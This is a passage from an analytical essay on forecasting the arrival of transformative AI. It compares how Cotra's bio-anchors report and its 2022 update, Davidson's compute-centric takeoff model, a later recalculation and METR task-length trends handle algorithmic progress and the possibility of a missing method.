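Alexander still credits Yudkowsky for arguing that AI could arrive by multiple routes. Deep learning advanced faster than Cotra expected, so the early date became plausible without a new paradigm. But Yudkowsky had been more doubtful about this route. In 2021, he suspected that the existing GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, even at brain scale. The large gains since then are evidence against his suspicion but don't refute it, because developers also changed the architecture, data and training.

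Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that the verdict comes too early, because his claim was about the first system to reach human-level intelligence, which nobody has built. He also allowed that such a system might arrive soon and use familiar methods, in which case, he wrote, Cotra's forecast must have failed somewhere else. His prediction of a new paradigm applied mainly if progress took until 2040 or later, so five years without one is weak evidence against him. This also makes his position hard to test, since it is compatible with deep learning either succeeding early or being replaced.

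Defenders can also question how much it means that progress stayed measurable. Researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as whatever physical compute doesn't explain, so they can express almost any improvement as an amount of effective compute. Yudkowsky warned in 2021 that people looking back from 2040 would find some trend that events had followed, but that nobody could say beforehand which one. Cotra chose effective compute in advance, which answers part of this criticism, but the rate of algorithmic progress that makes her model fit came later.

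Yudkowsky was suspicious of Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic progress from the start. He cites Platt's Law, which says that AI forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years away, and notes that Cotra's median of 2050 was exactly thirty years after her report. In his imagined dialogue with Open Philanthropy, when the other character mentions the halving time for algorithms, Yudkowsky jokes that he had been wondering which adjustable parameter produced the result.

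Yudkowsky returned to this point in a 2026 online discussion of Open Philanthropy's past beliefs, where he called his critique clearly correct in retrospect. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, recalled that he had replaced Cotra's parameters with ones he found more plausible and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky answered that if the method can give either 2030 or 2050, forecasters should admit that they start with an intuition and look for parameters to match. Kokotajlo said the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

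Both descriptions could be accurate, but evidence constrains some parameters more than others. Researchers can measure how quickly algorithms improve on existing tasks, and those measurements gave Cotra's critics a specific reason to change her rate of algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky's complaint is much stronger for the 2020 compute requirement, which nobody can measure in the same way.

Faster growth in effective compute makes errors in the estimated requirement change the forecast date less. Suppose that transformative AI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest training run of 2020. Developers would get there in about 22 years if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and in about 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold. If two forecasters disagree about the requirement by nine orders of magnitude, their dates differ by 16 years at the slower rate and by 9 at the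 faster one. This comparison assumes that growth continues and that both requirements are finite. If existing methods can't reach the target, faster growth in compute helps only by making it easier to find a method that can.

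## How have later forecasting models drawn the line?

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance. The first three were about what a transformative model would have to do and how it would learn to do it. Her view of research progress came fourth.

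### A lower bar

In 2020, Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in machine learning, provided this sped up AI progress many times over. If building an AI scientist would otherwise take ten more years, AI systems that speed up the field tenfold would cut that to about one. Automating a single field should be easier than automating all fields, so she lowered her estimates of both model size and horizon length.

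Cotra's main argument for long horizons had been that a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that this ability now took less compute to train, but she concluded that the first transformative models might not need it. A coding model can do useful AI research while staying close to its training data. Code also records most of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking behind an experiment.

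She still expected AI systems to eventually learn new skills efficiently, perhaps through algorithms that need far fewer examples than SGD. But she now thought this would probably happen after simpler models had greatly accelerated AI research. The lack of such an algorithm, which was a reason to expect a high compute requirement in the 2020 report, therefore hardly affects the forecast date in the update, because researchers can find the algorithm later with AI's help.

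This works only if the simpler models speed up the right kind of research. One reader of the update objected that automated systems can easily search through small changes to architectures and optimisers, but that a new learning algorithm is much harder to find. Another argued that human labour isn't the main bottleneck, because many advances came from combining fairly simple techniques with massive compute. If either is right, automating today's research tasks might produce a quick round of refinements, after which progress would stall without the method that Cotra had dropped from the requirement.

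She also added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Her old short-horizon anchor had a mean horizon of about 32 subjective seconds, while predicting the next word has a horizon of about one, which cuts the training compute required 32-fold. If affordable compute grows 1.9-fold a year and the requirement halves every two years, this brings the date forward by about three and a half years. The new anchor allows for reinforcement learning after pretraining, as long as that stage needs far less data. Reasoning training, which appeared two years later, fits this description fairly well.

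Cotra proposed replacing the simple trend in algorithmic progress with a model of how research investment produces results. Progress could be faster than the historical trend because profitable AI products would attract more investment and AI systems might do some of the research. In a reply to a reader, she predicted that coding models would automate more and more of a researcher's work, possibly quite fast, but without a long quiet period before everything "snaps into place". She didn't expect a sudden jump from someone discovering a "deep core of intelligence".

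Her confidence in existing methods rose only slightly. She had already given an 80% chance that scaling up 2020 techniques would work without an astronomical amount of compute. Deep learning kept improving between 2020 and 2022 when it could have stalled, but she had expected that.

### Progress that depends on research effort

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, built the kind of model that Cotra had proposed. He mainly wanted to know how quickly AI would go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of them. He simulated spending, hardware and algorithms together, so the model also gives a date for full automation.

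In "What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds" (2023), Tom Davidson keeps Cotra's 2020 baseline and counts every later improvement in training algorithms, which he calls "software", as a multiplier on compute. In this framework, developers reach full automation by improving and scaling up existing approaches, "not by discovering new algorithmic paradigms". A better optimiser and a replacement for the transformer would differ in the framework only in the size of the multiplier.

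What changes from Cotra's report is the source of the multiplier. She assumed a fixed halving time. In Davidson's model, progress depends on how much research people and AI systems do, with a parameter for the returns to that research. At the model's default value of 1.25, each doubling of research input produces 1.25 doublings of software quality:

**Yearly gain in software = (yearly growth in research input)^1.25**

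If research input grows 1.2-fold a year, software improves about 1.26-fold. For software to improve threefold, research input has to grow 2.4-fold. As AI takes over more research tasks, research input grows faster, so software improves faster and AI becomes more capable. On Davidson's best guesses, going from 20% to full automation would take about 5 years if AI contributed to research and about 12 years if it didn't.

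This feedback has no effect if the 2020 requirement is infinite. Davidson uses Cotra's requirement distribution, which gives some probability to the case where "no amount would be enough". In the model, an AI system that made researchers ten times more productive would therefore bring every finite anchor closer but would not make them any more likely to find a missing method. This is odd for a model whose main innovation is that research effort drives progress, because the extra help would presumably also benefit people looking for a new method.

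Davidson recognises that progress might also jump. His model can represent some jumps as a small gap in effective compute between 20% and full automation. His best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, with a plausible range from one to eight. He adjusted the results by eye to account for other kinds of jump and for delays in training and deployment. The simulations gave a 10% chance of going from 20% to full automation within 0.8 years, and he shortened that time to 0.3 years. His median stayed at about three years, so possible breakthroughs mainly affect the fast end of his estimate.

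The model also includes the compute needed to run AI. To automate a task across the economy, developers need a system that can do it and enough compute to run all the necessary copies. Davidson also allows that enormous amounts of running compute could bring full automation sooner. Cotra's rule doesn't allow for this, so it fits reasoning models poorly. Davidson's framework, published more than a year before o1, could represent longer thinking as extra running compute and count only the training gain as software.

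Davidson's median date was 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's model, although both used the same distribution for the compute required with 2020 methods. He attributes the difference to a higher limit on spending, faster research through automation, and the option of using more compute to run models.

### Crox's recalculation

In 2025, John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against newer data from Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten relies on this check for its 2030 date. It attributes that date to effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

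That explanation leaves out half of the recalculation. Crox, whose own figures were about 2.5-fold for the model's original growth rate and 12-fold for the measured one, also lowered the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. The two changes had similar effects on the date of full automation:

| Settings | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
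| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The date of 2030 is the average of three scenarios that Crox built around these results, with full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. Better measurements of growth explain only the move to late 2034. The further move to 2030 depends on a judgement about how close the systems of 2024 already were to full automation.

Crox estimated the compute needed for full automation from the abilities of existing AI systems. He guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks (with a range of 1% to 10%) and estimated that they had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Davidson's model puts six orders of magnitude of effective FLOP between 1% and full automation, so Crox needed a little over five to get there from 2.5%. His resulting estimate for full automation, 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, lies between the medians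 of Cotra's short-horizon and genome anchors, although Crox counts effective FLOP from a base year of 2022.

This avoids relying on brains and evolution, but nobody has measured the 2.5% directly. Developers hadn't disclosed the size of o1, so Crox inferred it from the price they charged. His estimate of effective compute had no separate term for the gain from reasoning training, so any ability o1 gained from that training makes the remaining distance look shorter. A forecaster who then raised the yearly rate of algorithmic progress because of reasoning training would count that gain twice.

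Crox used a threefold yearly gain in software and kept Davidson's returns parameter at 1.25, so he had to assume that research input grows 2.4-fold a year. The threefold figure includes the switch to transformers, so in the recalculated model that switch counts as an ordinary result of a growing research workforce.

He had considered less regular progress but saw no reason to add particular breakthroughs or plateaus in advance, because one smooth curve could approximate a bumpy one. He also noted that algorithms might act more like an exponent on compute than a multiplier, which is how a scale-dependent gain behaves. He thought reasoning training might raise algorithmic progress from 3× a year to 10× or more, which would make the earliest of his three scenarios the closest match.

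Even in his slowest scenario, which he describes as a world in which deep learning hits a wall, AI automates nearly all tasks by about 2036. In this scenario, progress in hardware and algorithms slows sharply, the gap between 1% and full automation widens to eight orders of magnitude, and the requirement rises to 10³⁵ effective FLOP. The model can't represent the view that existing methods are incapable of reaching full automation.

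### Forecasts from task length

Some forecasters estimate the length of the tasks AI would have to complete instead of the compute it would require. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project guessed that AI could begin serious self-improvement once it handles tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months. The target might be quite a different number on METR's scale, which doesn't translate perfectly into real work.

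Suppose the scales match and AI starts from 16-hour tasks, the longest that METR thinks its current tests can measure reliably. Tasks that take three working weeks (about 120 hours) would then be 2.9 doublings away, and tasks that take three working months (about 500 hours) would be five doublings away.

| Target | Doubling every 89 days (trend since 2024) | Doubling every 196 days (trend since 2019) |
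|---|---|---|
| Three working weeks | 9 months | 19 months |
| Three working months | 15 months | 32 months |

This calculation does not separate reductions in training compute from new methods. If developers invent something that lets AI complete longer tasks, the trend includes it, whether the old method would have needed ten times as much compute or could never have done the tasks. Forecasters therefore don't need to make an untestable extrapolation of the old method, but the calculation also gives them no reason to expect the trend to continue, because a doubling time contains no information about where the next improvement will come from.

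Forecasters face the classification problem again when they choose a column. Someone who extends the 89-day trend assumes that reasoning training will keep producing gains, or that developers will find something else about as useful. A forecaster who thinks 2024 brought a one-off improvement may prefer 196 days. If the AI Futures Project is right that general skills may make each doubling easier than the last, progress could be faster than either column implies.

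If a necessary method were missing, the trend would flatten before it reached the target. A forecaster can allow for this by giving some probability to a plateau, much as Cotra gave some to her residual. But the forecaster can't get that probability from the data, because a trend that will level off at 100 hours may look the same at 16 hours as one that will keep rising.

### When the missing piece is an idea

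All these forecasts assume that more resources lead fairly reliably to better AI. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, an essay by a sceptic of very early dates, questions this assumption even in the most extreme case, where developers have enough compute to rerun evolution. The essay broadly accepts that rerunning evolution would eventually work, but argues that setting it up would take major conceptual progress as well as a huge engineering effort. Its author expects a first attempt to produce basically nothing, with life never getting started or the simulated creatures never getting far beyond what the designers built in.

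If that is right, the evolution anchor isn't a pure compute requirement, because developers with 10⁴¹ FLOP would still lack a method. The anchor's 10% weight then belongs with the residual, which would double to 20%. This hardly changes the forecast before 2050, because almost nobody expects a training run of that size to be affordable by then. The essay's argument does weaken the case for a small residual. Cotra argued that no expert could confidently predict that so large a search would fail, but the essay gives a specific reason to expect failure, at least at first. Her best answer is that the 2020 requirement already allows for several years of design work, so the dispute is over whether those years would be enough.

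*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* also argues that adding people barely speeds up sequential progress, in which each idea depends on the one before. In Davidson's model, by contrast, research effort drives software progress. Both could be right about different kinds of work. A thousand researchers can test a thousand learning-rate schedules in parallel, but they may not reach a new theory of learning much sooner than fifty would. On that view, a measured threefold gain each year shows how quickly a large workforce improves existing methods, but it is little help in predicting when someone will have the next necessary idea or how much compute the resulting system would use.

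| Forecast | Algorithmic progress | Missing method | Breakthrough during the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 report | Fixed halving time, up to a cap | Expensive anchors and a 10% residual | Left out of the calculation |
| Cotra's 2022 update | Depends on research investment | Efficient learning no longer required | Gradual gains expected, not a sudden jump |
| Davidson | Any gain in software, driven by research effort | "No amount would be enough" | Only as a small compute gap or an adjustment by eye |
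| Crox's recalculation | About 3× a year | A wider gap and slower growth | Only as a faster rate |
| Task-length trend | Anything that lets AI complete longer tasks | A plateau, if the forecaster adds one | Absorbed into the trend |
| *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* | No rate given | Conceptual progress | Possible, but extra researchers barely hasten it |

None of the compute models includes an effect of research effort on the chance of a breakthrough in the residual case, though a forecaster could easily add one. Suppose the chance of finding a workable new method is 1% a year, and partial automation makes AI research 1.8 times faster. If the chance rises in proportion, to 1.8% a year, the probability of finding the method within ten years is 17% instead of 10%. This increase adds less than one percentage point to the forecast with Cotra's residual of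 10%, and three and a half points with a sceptic's residual of 50%.

A much larger speed-up would add more, but it would contradict the assumption that existing methods are not enough. Under Cotra's 2022 definition, AI that accelerated its own field tenfold would already be transformative, so existing methods would have been sufficient. AI can therefore help find a missing method only to the extent that it is capable without that method.
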